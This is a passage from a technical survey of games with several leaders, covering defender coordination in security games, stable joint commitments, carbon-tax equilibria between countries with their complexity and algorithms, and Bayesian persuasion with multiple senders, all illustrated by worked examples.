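The guarantee can be loose relative to the payoffs. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defender with one guard would cover target 1 with probability 0.49 and target 2 with probability 0.51. For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, Mutzari and colleagues show that the defender could gain at most 0.265 by changing its strategy, or 0.665 if the numbers in the game may also be off by 0.01.

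### Pooling the boats

Independent patrols waste effort. In the port, both boats are at the container yard about 15 per cent of the time, when one would be enough. Suppose the agencies draw one of three plans with equal probability:

| Plan | Police boat | Coast Guard boat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Container yard | Tanker berth |
| 2 | Town quay | Container yard |
| 3 | Town quay | Tanker berth |

Every target now has a coverage of 2/3 instead of 0.618. If the attacker still goes to the yard, each agency gets 2.667 instead of 2.618.

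The agencies must first agree on a plan, and Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) show how difficult that can be in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*. In their model, a coordinator asks the defenders for their payoffs and then allocates all the resources. Ideally the allocation would be *efficient*, meaning that no other allocation would help one defender without hurting another. It would also leave no defender worse off than in an uncoordinated equilibrium, and no defender would gain by lying about its payoffs.

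With three or more targets, no coordinator can always ensure both that defenders report truthfully and that none does worse than it would alone. The proof treats the coordinator as a voting rule that chooses which target the attacker will hit. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of three or more options and nobody can gain by voting insincerely, one voter, the dictator, always gets its way. A defender who disagrees with the dictator may do better alone.

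A coordinator that knows the payoffs can satisfy the other two conditions in polynomial time. It computes an uncoordinated equilibrium and then solves one linear program per target, maximising the defenders' total payoff while leaving none of them worse off. All three conditions can be met together if the defenders are in a known equilibrium, every target is partly protected, and no defender's ranking depends on coverage. In that case the coordinator keeps the attack on the same target and protects that target as well as possible. The three plans for the port do this. Once the yard is the target of the attack, both agencies want it safer, so the coordinator does not need to ask them anything.

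The coordinator may also be unable to enforce its plan. This does not matter in the port, because neither agency can gain by skipping shifts. But Gan and colleagues describe a game with three defenders and five targets in which every efficient plan puts the equivalent of 1.35 guards on two particular targets. Only one defender wants to keep the attacker away from those two, and it has a single guard, so the plan also needs guards from the others. They would skip their shifts there to draw the attacker in. No plan in that game is efficient, self-enforcing and at least as good for everyone as acting alone.

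Binding contracts make agreement easier. Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, call an arrangement stable if no group of defenders can make all its members better off by leaving, whatever the remaining defenders do. They prove that a stable plan for all the defenders together always exists and give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one, although finding every stable arrangement is NP-hard even with two defenders. This stability depends on the threat that the remaining defenders will join forces against those who leave. In work on imprecise attackers, Mutzari and colleagues give a four-defender game in which no arrangement is stable if the remaining defenders cannot coordinate.

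### Agreements that a leader can leave

Leaders can also commit jointly outside security games, through the stable agreements described in the previous section. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti work out the details for any finite game with any number of leaders and followers in *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*.

The device that draws the joint plan first publishes a probability distribution over plans for each possible sequence of departures, including the one with no departures. In the *agreement stage*, the leaders decide whether to stay or leave, and each departure starts a new round of decisions among those who remain. The stage ends when everyone in a round stays, and the device then draws a plan from the distribution for the departures that occurred.

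One of the paper's examples has two leaders and no other players:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 4** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row 5** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The device could propose Row 1 and Left, which gives leader 2 nothing. If leader 2 leaves, the device tells leader 1 to play Row 5, which also gives leader 2 nothing. Leader 2 therefore has no reason to leave, and the agreement is stable. But the threat of Row 5 is not credible, because once leader 2 had left, leader 1 would do better to leave as well and get 1.

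An agreement is *perfectly stable* if no remaining leader wants to leave after any sequence of departures. Row 2 and Left can be part of such an agreement. If leader 2 leaves, the device proposes Row 3 and Right, which gives each player a payoff of 1. Leader 2 already gets 1 by staying, and leader 1 would not gain by leaving too.

Every game also has a perfectly stable agreement that is efficient for the leaders among all perfectly stable ones. But if the plan for the leaders who remain after each departure must also be efficient, there may be no such agreement. In the paper's counterexample with three leaders, leaders 1 and 2 could each get 2 by being the first to leave, and no plan gives both of them 2.

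The algorithms use a subroutine to find the best plan that followers are willing to obey and that gives some leaders at least a minimum payoff. To find the best stable agreement, they run it once per leader, to find the plan that most punishes that leader for departing, and then twice more. The subroutine takes polynomial time for games written out as payoff tables, for symmetric games, for games in which only the number of players choosing each action matters, and for some games on networks. The subroutine can also be used to find an efficient, perfectly stable agreement quickly. Finding the best perfectly stable agreement for a given objective, such as the leaders' total payoff, is much harder. The method by Castiglioni and colleagues can run the subroutine 5,121 times for ten leaders, and no polynomial-time algorithm can check perfect stability in general unless P equals NP.

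An equilibrium is easier to guarantee here than in the port because a leader who leaves cannot move the attacker by announcing a new schedule, so its payoff never jumps. The same restriction also limits how well the model applies to patrols. Gan and colleagues object that a police force often cannot turn itself into a follower, that leaders may misreport their preferences, and that the threats may leave a player worse off than with no coordination.

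### Attackers of unknown type

Most of these models have a single attacker whose payoffs the defenders know. The private information in the coordinator's problem concerns the defenders. The imprecise attacker of Mutzari and colleagues comes closest to a hidden type, since each small error in its judgement has the same effect as a different set of payoffs. But those payoffs must all be similar, so the model does not cover a port that might face either a thief or a terrorist.

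When attacker types differ, no single set of coverages generally makes all of them indifferent among the targets. Suppose that half the attackers in the port get 2 instead of 1 from a successful attack on the tanker berth. At a coverage of 0.618 everywhere, the ordinary type is indifferent, but the new type expects 0.76 at the berth and 0.38 elsewhere. The new type would be indifferent if coverage at the berth rose to 0.81, but the ordinary type would then never attack there. The construction also needs a single target *t*\* that every attacker will choose once a defender guards it slightly less, and a change that breaks one type's tie may leave another type attacking somewhere else.

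None of these works shows whether ε-equilibria still exist for every positive ε when the attacker's type is hidden. Even if they do, a fast general algorithm for finding them is unlikely, because each defender would have to solve the NP-hard problem of committing against an unknown type every time it checked whether to change its plan.

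## Countries regulating their own energy producers

In the model that Carvalho and colleagues study, each leader has its own followers, whereas the defenders in the port all faced the same attacker. Each country sets taxes for its domestic energy producers, who see the taxes and then decide how much to produce. The countries also trade energy with one another. A leader's announcement can change another leader's payoff, but not the behaviour of the other leader's followers.

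Models with several leaders go back to *A Multiple Leader Stackelberg Model and Analysis* (Sherali, 1984), which extended von Stackelberg's two-firm market to several leading firms. *A stochastic multiple-leader Stackelberg Model* (DeMiguel and Xu, 2009) added uncertain demand. Its leaders know only the probability distribution of demand when they fix their output, while the followers see the actual demand, so demand works like a type that all followers share. Under mild assumptions, this model has exactly one equilibrium.

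Operations researchers call games of this kind *equilibrium problems with equilibrium constraints*. Each leader optimises subject to the constraint that its followers are in equilibrium, and the leaders must also be in equilibrium with one another.

### Taxes and trade

In the version that Carvalho and colleagues tested, each country chooses its taxes, imports and exports to minimise the social cost of its producers' emissions, plus what it pays for imports, minus what it earns from exports. It may also count tax revenue as income. Caps on the taxes and a limit on the domestic price are fixed in advance. Each producer chooses the output that maximises its profit given the other domestic producers' output, and the domestic price falls as supply rises. The international price adjusts until total imports equal total exports.

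Suppose a country has one producer, which earns (10 − *t*)*q* − *q*²/2 from producing *q* units at a tax of *t* per unit. It produces 10 − *t* units if the tax is below 10, and nothing otherwise. If the country can set any tax from 0 to 15, its *feasible set*, meaning all the pairs (*t*, *q*) it can bring about, consists of two line segments, one from (0, 10) to (10, 0) and the other from (10, 0) to (15, 0).

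This set is not *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. The pairs (0, 10) and (15, 0) belong to it, but their midpoint (7.5, 5) does not, because the producer would make 2.5 units at a tax of 7.5.

At the producer's optimum, either its output is zero or its profit from one more tiny unit is zero. Each such *complementarity condition* gives two cases, and in each case the possible combinations form a polyhedron, which is like a polytope but may be unbounded. With *m* conditions, the feasible set is a union of up to 2^*m* polyhedra. Conversely, any finite union of polyhedra can describe a leader's choices against a single follower.

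A follower can turn the leader's continuous choice into a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the leader chooses *x* between 0 and 1, and the follower then chooses the smallest *y* that is at least −*x* and at least *x* − 1. If the leader must also ensure that *y* is not negative, *x* can only be 0 or 1. The leader therefore faces an integer program, even though all the objectives and constraints are linear.

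### Does an equilibrium exist?

A mixed equilibrium always exists if every leader's feasible set is bounded. A leader's payoff is linear in its own choices, so some corner of one of its polyhedra is always a best response. There are finitely many corners, so the leaders are in effect playing a finite game, to which Nash's theorem applies. Ties could destroy the equilibrium in the Quiet/Loud game, but they cannot here, because each follower has only one leader and can break ties in that leader's favour.

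A pure equilibrium, in which no country randomises, may not exist. Carvalho and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even with two leaders, one follower each and bounded sets. The question is whether there are announcements such that, for all deviations, no leader gains, and this "for all" form is typical of such problems.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an interval contains a whole number that no subset of a given list of whole numbers adds up to. For the list 1, 2, 5, the answer is yes for the interval from 4 to 7, because no subset adds up to 4, and no for the interval from 5 to 8. Eggermont and Woeginger proved in 2013 that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

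One leader, the Hider, picks a number *s* in the interval and writes it in binary, using followers' constraints like the one above to force each digit to be 0 or 1. The other leader, the Seeker, can take a safe payoff of *T* − 1, where *T* is a constant, or look for a subset that adds up to exactly *s*, which gives a payoff of *T*. A smaller sum gives at most *T* − 1, and the constraints rule out a larger one.

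While the Seeker plays the safe option, the Hider's payoff does not depend on *s*. If some *s* has no matching subset, there is an equilibrium in which the Hider picks that *s* and the Seeker plays the safe option. If every *s* has a matching subset, the Seeker always gains by switching away from the safe option. But the Hider's best response to that switch leaves the Seeker with nothing, so the Seeker returns to the safe option, and no pure equilibrium exists.

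If even one leader's feasible set is unbounded, deciding whether a *mixed* equilibrium exists is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard. In the proof, one leader, the Namer, chooses *s*. The other, the Packer, gets a lower payoff unless it copies *s* and packs a bag of that size as full as possible. The Packer can use each number on the list once, plus a filler of size 1/2. If some subset adds up to exactly *s*, the Packer uses it and has no room for the filler. Otherwise at least 1 unit of space is left, and the Packer adds the filler.

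The Namer also chooses a number with no upper limit. It receives that number if the Packer leaves out the filler, and 0 otherwise. With the list 1, 2, 5, a Namer who names 4 gets 0 whatever else it does, so it has no reason to deviate. In the interval from 5 to 8 the Packer never uses the filler, so the Namer can always gain by choosing a larger number and no equilibrium exists, even if the players randomise.

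*Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (2020) uses the same puzzle to show that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for two players who each solve a linear integer program.

### Σ₂ᵖ-hard does not mean doubly exponential

A computer can solve any problem in Σ₂ᵖ in singly exponential time by trying every *x* and, for each one, every *y*. For the puzzle about sums, it can list the sums of all subsets and look for a gap. Carvalho and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they suggest in their introduction that, barring a major surprise in complexity theory, Σ₂ᵖ-hardness implies a running time of at least the order of 2^(2^*n*). Twenty numbers have about a million subsets, whereas 2^(2^20) has more than 315,000 digits.

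Nobody has proved that problems in Σ₂ᵖ need more than polynomial time, since such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. A 2019 version of the paper gives the doubly exponential figure as an upper bound on the running time of its own algorithm. That algorithm may have to list exponentially many polyhedra and then solve a problem that takes time exponential in the length of the list.

Unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal, a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem has no compact integer program (*Operational Research*, 2023), so the hardness result rules out using one to decide in general whether several leaders have an equilibrium. With a single leader, by contrast, DOBSS could express the whole problem as one program of moderate size for a standard solver. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne and Johannes, 2026) shows that, for a large family of NP-complete problems,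 adding a second decision-maker who responds to the first makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Relaxing the problem can make it easier. *On the Computational Complexity of Quasi-Variational Inequalities and Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) shows that, when all the sets involved are convex, finding an approximate relaxed equilibrium between leaders is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game.

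### Finding equilibria through lotteries

Carvalho and colleagues' algorithms replace each country's feasible set with its *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it. In the tax example, the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 10), (10, 0) and (15, 0), which includes the impossible pair (7.5, 5). A country can achieve that pair on average by drawing a tax of 0 or 15 with equal probability. Since payoffs are linear, only these averages matter, so a pure equilibrium of the convex game corresponds to a mixed equilibrium of the original one, and if the convex game has no pure equilibrium, the original has no mixed one.

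The basic algorithm works in four steps:

1. It lists the polyhedra that make up each country's feasible set.
2. It describes each convex hull with linear constraints, writing every point as a weighted average of points from the polyhedra.
3. It writes down the conditions for every country's optimum at once. These are again either-or conditions, and together they form a *linear complementarity problem*, which an integer programming solver can handle.
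4. It reads the weights in the solution as the probabilities of a lottery.

To search for pure equilibria only, the algorithm requires one weight per country to equal 1.

Listing every polyhedron can take too long, so a faster version, *inner approximation*, starts with only a few polyhedra for each country. It solves this smaller game and checks whether any country could gain by switching to another strategy in its full feasible set. If so, it adds the polyhedron that contains that strategy and repeats. If the smaller game has no equilibrium, it adds polyhedra without such a strategy to guide the choice.

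We can infer little about the full game from results for a smaller one. In an example from *The Cut-and-Play Algorithm* (2021), one player chooses *x* ≥ 1, the other chooses ξ between 1 and 2, and both want to minimise *x*ξ. Both choose 1 in equilibrium. If the second player can instead choose any ξ between −1 and 2, it chooses −1. The first player then wants *x* to be as large as possible, and since *x* has no upper limit, there is no equilibrium.

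Carvalho and colleagues tested the algorithms on invented energy markets with up to three producers per country and a limit of 30 minutes per game. The average times count each unsolved game as 30 minutes, and the column for inner approximation shows its best variant:

| Games | Listing all polyhedra | Inner approximation | Pure equilibria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **149 games, 3 to 5 countries** | 140 solved, 120 s | 149 solved, 4 s | 122 solved, 328 s |
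| **50 games, 7 countries** | 20 solved, 1,174 s | 47 solved, 263 s | 10 solved, 1,442 s |

In the first set, 82 of the 149 games had no equilibrium. The theorem about bounded sets does not cover these games because the model puts no upper limit on trade. Listing all the polyhedra was the quickest way to prove that no equilibrium existed, since inner approximation has to add every polyhedron before it can rule one out.

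*Cut-and-Play* first enlarges each country's strategy set by dropping the either-or conditions, then solves the resulting convex game. If a country's strategy in the solution lies outside the convex hull of its true strategy set, the algorithm either adds a linear constraint that excludes the strategy but nothing in the hull, or restores one of the either-or conditions. On 50 games with seven countries and seven producers each, it found an equilibrium in 41 within five minutes per game, while inner approximation solved none. On the smaller seven-country games, an improved inner approximation solved all 50 in about seven seconds on average, and *Cut-and-Play* solved 47.

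### What the energy model predicts

Carvalho and colleagues also compared policies in 50 invented two-country markets. Allowing trade reduced total emissions by 35.9 per cent on average and never raised them, because clean producers in one country replaced dirty ones in the other. When governments counted tax revenue as income, they set lower taxes to keep taxed production up, and total emissions were higher in 40 of the 50 markets.

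The finding about revenue is the weaker of the two. Revenue is the tax times the output, which is not linear, so the researchers replaced this product with linear bounds. As a result, a country's revenue in the model can be higher than what it would collect. Both findings also describe whichever equilibrium the algorithm found, and a game may have others.

In a case study of Chile and Argentina using 2018–2019 data, opening trade led Chile to raise its carbon tax and import electricity from Argentina's gas plants, which pushed up Argentine prices. When Chile had an extra 40 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, Argentina instead imported 12 terawatt-hours a year from Chile, compared with its annual demand of 129 terawatt-hours.

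### Solvers since 2024

A government may not want to set its taxes at random, so methods that find pure equilibria are useful. *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) searches for them with the *Nikaido–Isoda function*, which adds up how much each player could gain by deviating alone. The sum is zero exactly when the strategies form a pure equilibrium. In the Quiet/Loud game, it equals 1 when leader 1 announces 1/2 and leader 2 announces Quiet, because leader 2 could gain 1 by switching and leader 1 could gain nothing. If the algorithm terminates, it has either found a pure equilibrium or proved that none exists. It outperformed MibS, a general solver for two-level problems, on the integer and knapsack games in the tests.

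*Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games* (2025) extends this approach to approximate equilibria. *A Regularized Nikaido-Isoda Function Approach to Multi-Leader-Follower Games* (2026) applies a modified version of the Nikaido-Isoda function to games with leaders and followers.

In *A Gauss-Seidel method for solving multi-leader-multi-follower games*, Franci, Fabiani and colleagues (2024) instead let the leaders best respond in turn, as in diagonalisation, and write the followers' either-or conditions as big-M constraints like those in DOBSS. They prove that the procedure converges in *potential games*, where a single function tracks every leader's gain from deviating, so each best response moves the function in the same direction. In their example, the leaders are ride-hailing platforms and the followers are drivers.

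*Mobility-as-a-service (MaaS) system as a multi-leader-multi-follower game* (2026) models a transport market by combining the optimality conditions of all leaders and followers into one large system. The model always has an equilibrium, but it is generally not unique.

### Producers with hidden costs

Carvalho and colleagues assume that all players know one another's payoffs. Their model can still represent a producer of unknown type by treating each type as a separate follower, weighted by its probability.

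Suppose the producer in the tax example is equally likely to be a low-cost type, who makes 10 − *t* units, or a high-cost type, who makes 6 − *t*, and that neither makes less than zero. At a tax of 4, the types make 6 and 2 units, so the country expects 4 units. At a tax of 8, they make 2 and 0, so it expects 1. The possible taxes now fall into three ranges. Both types produce below a tax of 6, only the low-cost type produces between 6 and 10, and neither produces above 10.

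This construction meets the model's conditions. Each copy of the producer responds only to its own country's taxes and solves the same kind of problem as before. The country's expected payoff is a weighted sum of its payoffs from the copies, so it is still linear. A limit on the domestic price becomes one linear constraint per type. If several producers compete and each knows only its own costs, each type responds to the average output of its rivals, so the conditions remain linear. Three producers with two types each count as six followers.

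With bounded feasible sets, a mixed equilibrium still exists when types are hidden. Whether the same holds for defenders of shared targets is an open question. Hidden types do make the equilibrium harder to compute, because each type adds either-or conditions, and each condition can double the number of polyhedra.

When leaders commit to probabilities, as the airport police do, their payoff is not linear, because it multiplies the probability of an action by the follower's response. Replacing each product with a single variable, as DOBSS does, gives one polyhedron for each response profile, and the payoff is linear on it. The Quiet/Loud game still does not fit the convex-hull method, which requires each leader's feasible set to stay fixed. The game's follower responds to both leaders, so one leader's announcement changes what the other can bring about.

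## Several informed senders and one receiver

A leader can influence a follower by changing its payoffs, as a country does when it taxes a producer, or by deciding what the follower will learn. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the leader is called the *sender* and the follower the *receiver*. The receiver has to act without knowing the *state*, some fact that affects its payoff. The sender commits to a *signalling rule*, which gives the probability of each signal in each state, then observes the state and sends a signal according to the rule. The receiver knows the rule, uses the signal to update its beliefs about the state, and takes the action that is best for it given those beliefs. The firm that sent start-ups hints about its research team was also a sender, but its hints were about its own action, whereas here the sender does not control the state.

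### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses in advance how to investigate, for instance which tests to order, and must report the full outcome.

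Without an investigation the judge always acquits. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Incriminating reports then occur with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of them concern guilty defendants. The judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting after such a report, and convicts because ties are broken in the prosecutor's favour. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants despite knowing that 70 per cent are innocent. The judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as without any investigation.

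One sender can find its best rule with a linear program, because each signal can simply recommend an action. If two signals lead the receiver to take the same action, the sender can merge them, and the receiver will still want to take that action. Write μ(ω) for the probability of state ω, π(*b* | ω) for the probability of recommending *b* in that state, and *L* and *F* for the sender's and the receiver's payoffs. The program is:

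maximise Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_b π(*b* | ω) · *L*(ω, *b*)

subject to Σ_ω μ(ω) · π(*b* | ω) · [*F*(ω, *b*) − *F*(ω, *c*)] ≥ 0 for all actions *b* and *c*,

where the probabilities π are non-negative and sum to 1 in each state. This is Myerson's program with a single follower type and with the state in place of the leader's action. If the prosecutor recommends convicting a share *y* of guilty defendants and a share *x* of innocent ones, the program maximises 0.3*y* + 0.7*x* subject to 0.3*y* ≥ 0.7*x*. The solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 3/7.

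### A second sender

*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies several senders who all observe the same state and commit to their signaling rules simultaneously. Each sender then draws one signal, independently of the others given the state, and the receiver sees all the signals before acting. One example is a driver who works for both Uber and Lyft. Both firms know more about current demand than the driver does, and each wants the driver to take its orders. The senders cannot hold a conversation with the receiver, whereas competing chatbots could hold one with a user.

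Suppose the judge also sees a laboratory test designed by someone else, which is positive for 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 40 per cent of innocent ones. The prosecutor still incriminates every guilty defendant, and has to choose the share *x* of innocent defendants to incriminate:

| Share of innocent defendants incriminated | Judge convicts after an incriminating report if the test is | Conviction rate | Best point in the range |
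|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/7 | positive or negative | 0.3 + 0.7*x* | 0.40 at *x* = 1/7 |
| above 1/7, up to 6/7 | positive | 0.24 + 0.28*x* | 0.48 at *x* = 6/7 |
| above 6/7 | neither | 0 | 0 |

The prosecutor's best response is to incriminate 6/7 of the innocent defendants and give up on convictions after a negative test. Keeping the original 3/7 would give a conviction rate of only 0.36.

If the other senders' rules stay fixed, a sender's payoff is generally piecewise linear in its own probabilities, like that of a leader facing several follower types. It can jump wherever the receiver's belief crosses a border between two actions. The payoff is not linear in all the senders' rules together, because the probability of a combination of signals is the product of the senders' separate probabilities.

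In the Quiet/Loud game, each announcement a rival might make acted like a follower type, so a rival certain to make one particular announcement added no types. With several informed senders, a rival's announcement adds types even when everyone knows what it is, because each signal the rival may send leaves the receiver with a different belief.

A sender with enough signals could still use a linear program in which each signal recommends a response profile, which lists one receiver action for each signal the rival might send. With ten rival signals and four receiver actions, there are more than a million profiles. With only two states, at most 31 of them can occur, and a similar limit holds for a leader with two actions. The program becomes unmanageable when the number of states grows too.

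### Why the best response is hard to find

Hossain and colleagues prove that finding a sender's best response is NP-hard even with two senders. Their proof starts from *public persuasion*, in which one sender sends the same signal to *k* receivers with different preferences, and each receiver answers yes or no. Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu proved in 2017 that, in this setting, getting within 1/9 of the sender's best average payoff is NP-hard when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

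The reduction replaces the *k* receivers with a single receiver who hears one of *k* signals from a rival sender. The original states have half the total probability, and *k* new "marker" states share the other half equally. The rival always sends signal *j* in marker state *j* and picks one of its *k* signals at random in an original state.

The receiver can choose "yes" or "no" on behalf of any of the *k* original receivers, and in the original states it gets the payoff that receiver would have got. In marker state *j*, it incurs a large penalty for choosing on behalf of anyone other than receiver *j*. After signal *j*, the only marker state still possible is *j*, so the receiver chooses on behalf of receiver *j*. The rival's signal carries no information about which original state has occurred, so the receiver chooses "yes" exactly when receiver *j* would have.

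The first sender could undo this by revealing that the state is an original one, since the marker states would then no longer deter the receiver from choosing on behalf of someone else. The receiver therefore has one more action, a trap. The trap gives the receiver a large gain in every original state and an equal loss in every marker state, and it gives the sender a far larger loss. To keep the receiver from choosing the trap, the sender must leave the original and marker states about equally likely after almost every signal. The sender's payoff is then about half of what the same rule would give in public persuasion, so a near-optimal response would provide a near-optimal rule for the *k* receivers.

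The theorem shows that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always get within 1/|Ω|⁶ of the optimum, where |Ω| is the number of states and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The tolerance is so small because the penalty for the trap is *k*⁵, and scaling all payoffs down by this factor turns an error of 1/*k* into one of 1/*k*⁶. With ten states the tolerance is one millionth, so the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within, say, 0.01 of the best response.

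Checking a proposed equilibrium might be easier than finding one, since it only requires deciding whether any sender could do better with a different rule. Hossain and colleagues conjecture that this is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Here, the proof of a "no" would be a better rule for one of the senders. The conjecture still appears to be open.

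### Finding an equilibrium

Hossain and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium among the senders is PPAD-hard, even with two senders, two states and four receiver actions. This result requires a particular tie-breaking rule and a receiver who does not have a unique best action in every state.

The proof starts from a two-player game in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such games is already PPAD-hard. Each sender's signals correspond to one player's actions, and the two states are equally likely. The receiver gets 0 for every action, so it is always indifferent. Its four actions are labeled (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). After each pair of signals, it breaks the tie by taking the action whose label matches the players' payoffs from the corresponding pair of actions. The senders receive the amounts on the label in one state and nothing in the other,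 so each sender's expected payoff is half the corresponding player's. If the two-player game is matching pennies, for example, each sender must choose between "heads" and "tails" with equal probability in the state where the senders receive the amounts on the label.

The receiver in this proof doesn't care about the state, so persuasion plays no part. If the receiver always took the same action when indifferent, every pair of rules would be an equilibrium. The theorem shows that arbitrary tie-breaking can make equilibria hard to find, but it has little bearing on receivers with strict preferences.

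### Full revelation

If the receiver has a unique best action in each state, and there are at least two senders, each with as many signals as states, then it is an equilibrium for every sender to reveal the state. Finding this equilibrium requires no search. A sender gains nothing by changing its rule, because another sender still reveals the state and the receiver still takes its best action. If the receiver had two equally good actions in some state, a sender's signal could affect which one it took, and revealing the state might no longer be that sender's best response.

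Senders can also manage with fewer signals. Hossain and colleagues prove that *n* senders with *s* signals each have an equilibrium that reveals the receiver's best action if *s*^(*n*−1) is at least the number of states or the number of receiver actions, whichever is smaller. For example, three senders with two signals each are enough for four actions. The first two send the action's number in binary, one digit each, and the third reports whether the digits differ. Any two of the signals determine the third, so the receiver can still identify its best action if one sender changes its rule. With five senders, two signals each are enough for 16 actions.

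Full revelation is ideal for the receiver, but senders may prefer other equilibria. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, sender 1 gets 1 if the receiver takes action 1, sender 2 gets 1 if it takes action 3, and the receiver's payoffs are:

| State | Probability | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.15 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.35 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
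| **3** | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **4** | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Under full revelation, each sender gets 0.15 and the receiver gets 1. In another equilibrium, sender 1 sends the same signal in state 1 and with probability 3/7 in state 2, and sender 2 does the same with states 3 and 4. Each sender then gets 0.3 and the receiver gets 0.4.

This equilibrium also depends on how the receiver breaks ties. When the receiver thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely, all four actions give it a payoff of 0, and the same is true for states 3 and 4. Hossain and colleagues write that any tie-breaking rule favouring the senders works, but the equilibrium requires the receiver to take action 1 in the first case and action 3 in the second. If it broke every tie in favour of sender 1, sender 1 would get 0.6 and sender 2 would get 0.

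Senders with directly opposed interests cannot both gain in this way. Ravindran and Cui showed in 2022 that if the senders' payoffs always sum to zero and they have enough signals, full revelation is the only equilibrium.

### Searching for better equilibria with neural networks

To find equilibria that senders prefer, Hossain and colleagues look only for *local* ones, in which no sender can gain by changing its rule slightly. They first train a neural network to predict each sender's payoff from all the senders' rules. Ordinary networks are continuous, so they smooth over the jumps in the payoffs. In the network Hossain and colleagues use, the pattern of active units in the lower layers sets the weights of the upper layers, so the prediction can jump when the pattern changes.

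They then improve the rules with the *extra-gradient* method. Each sender takes a trial step in the direction that raises its predicted payoff, recalculates the best direction from there, then returns to its previous position and moves in the new direction. The researchers repeat this from 300 random starting points and keep the local equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

In random games with two senders, the local equilibria they found typically gave both senders more than full revelation did. They also compared networks on three more realistic games. The table shows the senders' average total payoff over 20 random versions of each game:

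| Game | Continuous network | Earlier discontinuous network | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven firms advertise product quality** | 0.498 | 0.599 | 0.699 |
| **Two firms with different prices and qualities** | 0.407 | 0.467 | 0.526 |
| **Uber and Lyft compete for a driver** | 3.216 | 3.783 | 4.344 |

The new network has a clear advantage in the first game, but the confidence intervals overlap in the other two. The test for a local equilibrium is also weak, because it tries only a random sample of rules that differ from the current one by at most 0.005 in any probability. A prosecutor who incriminated 1/7 of innocent defendants would pass the test, since any small change lowers the conviction rate. But raising the share to 6/7 would increase the rate from 0.40 to 0.48.

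### Senders who each know only part of the state

The argument for full revelation fails if each sender knows something the others do not, because nobody else can reveal what one sender hides. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure*, consider candidates who each know only their own quality and want to be selected. Suppose an employer hires one of ten candidates, each strong with probability 1/10. If all of them reveal their quality, each has a 10 per cent chance of being hired. If one candidate reveals nothing and the others reveal their quality, she is hired whenever the other nine are weak, which happens 39 per cent of the time.

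Revealing nothing is not an equilibrium either. A candidate who on rare occasions admitted to being weak would look slightly better than the others the rest of the time, so the employer would almost always hire her. In the only symmetric equilibrium, candidates reveal part of what they know, and the employer hires a strong candidate about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent under full information and 10 per cent under no information.

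Banerjee and colleagues prove that the employer would get at most 22.19 times as much with full information as in equilibrium, provided that the candidates' qualities are independent and never negative. A candidate's benefit from being selected may depend on her quality, as long as it doesn't fall when quality rises. The largest ratio they found in an example is 2. The bound applies only when an equilibrium exists. When candidates' benefits differ, no one knows whether one always exists, even if qualities vary continuously.

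The receiver can do better by committing first. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know only whether their own product is good, and a buyer who wants at most one good product. Suppose each product is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and the buyer chooses at random between two equally good sellers. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 25.5 per cent of the time. If one seller stays honest and the other also praises 3/7 of its bad products, as the prosecutor incriminated 3/7 of innocent defendants, the second seller makes a sale 42 per cent of the time. In this example, honesty is an equilibrium only if each product is good with probability at least 2/3.

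Teja and colleagues prove that a buyer who commits to a response rule before the sellers choose how to signal can make honesty an equilibrium for any prior and get the highest possible payoff. In this example, the buyer could announce that it will buy only when the signals prove a product is good. A seller who praised some bad products would then never make a sale.

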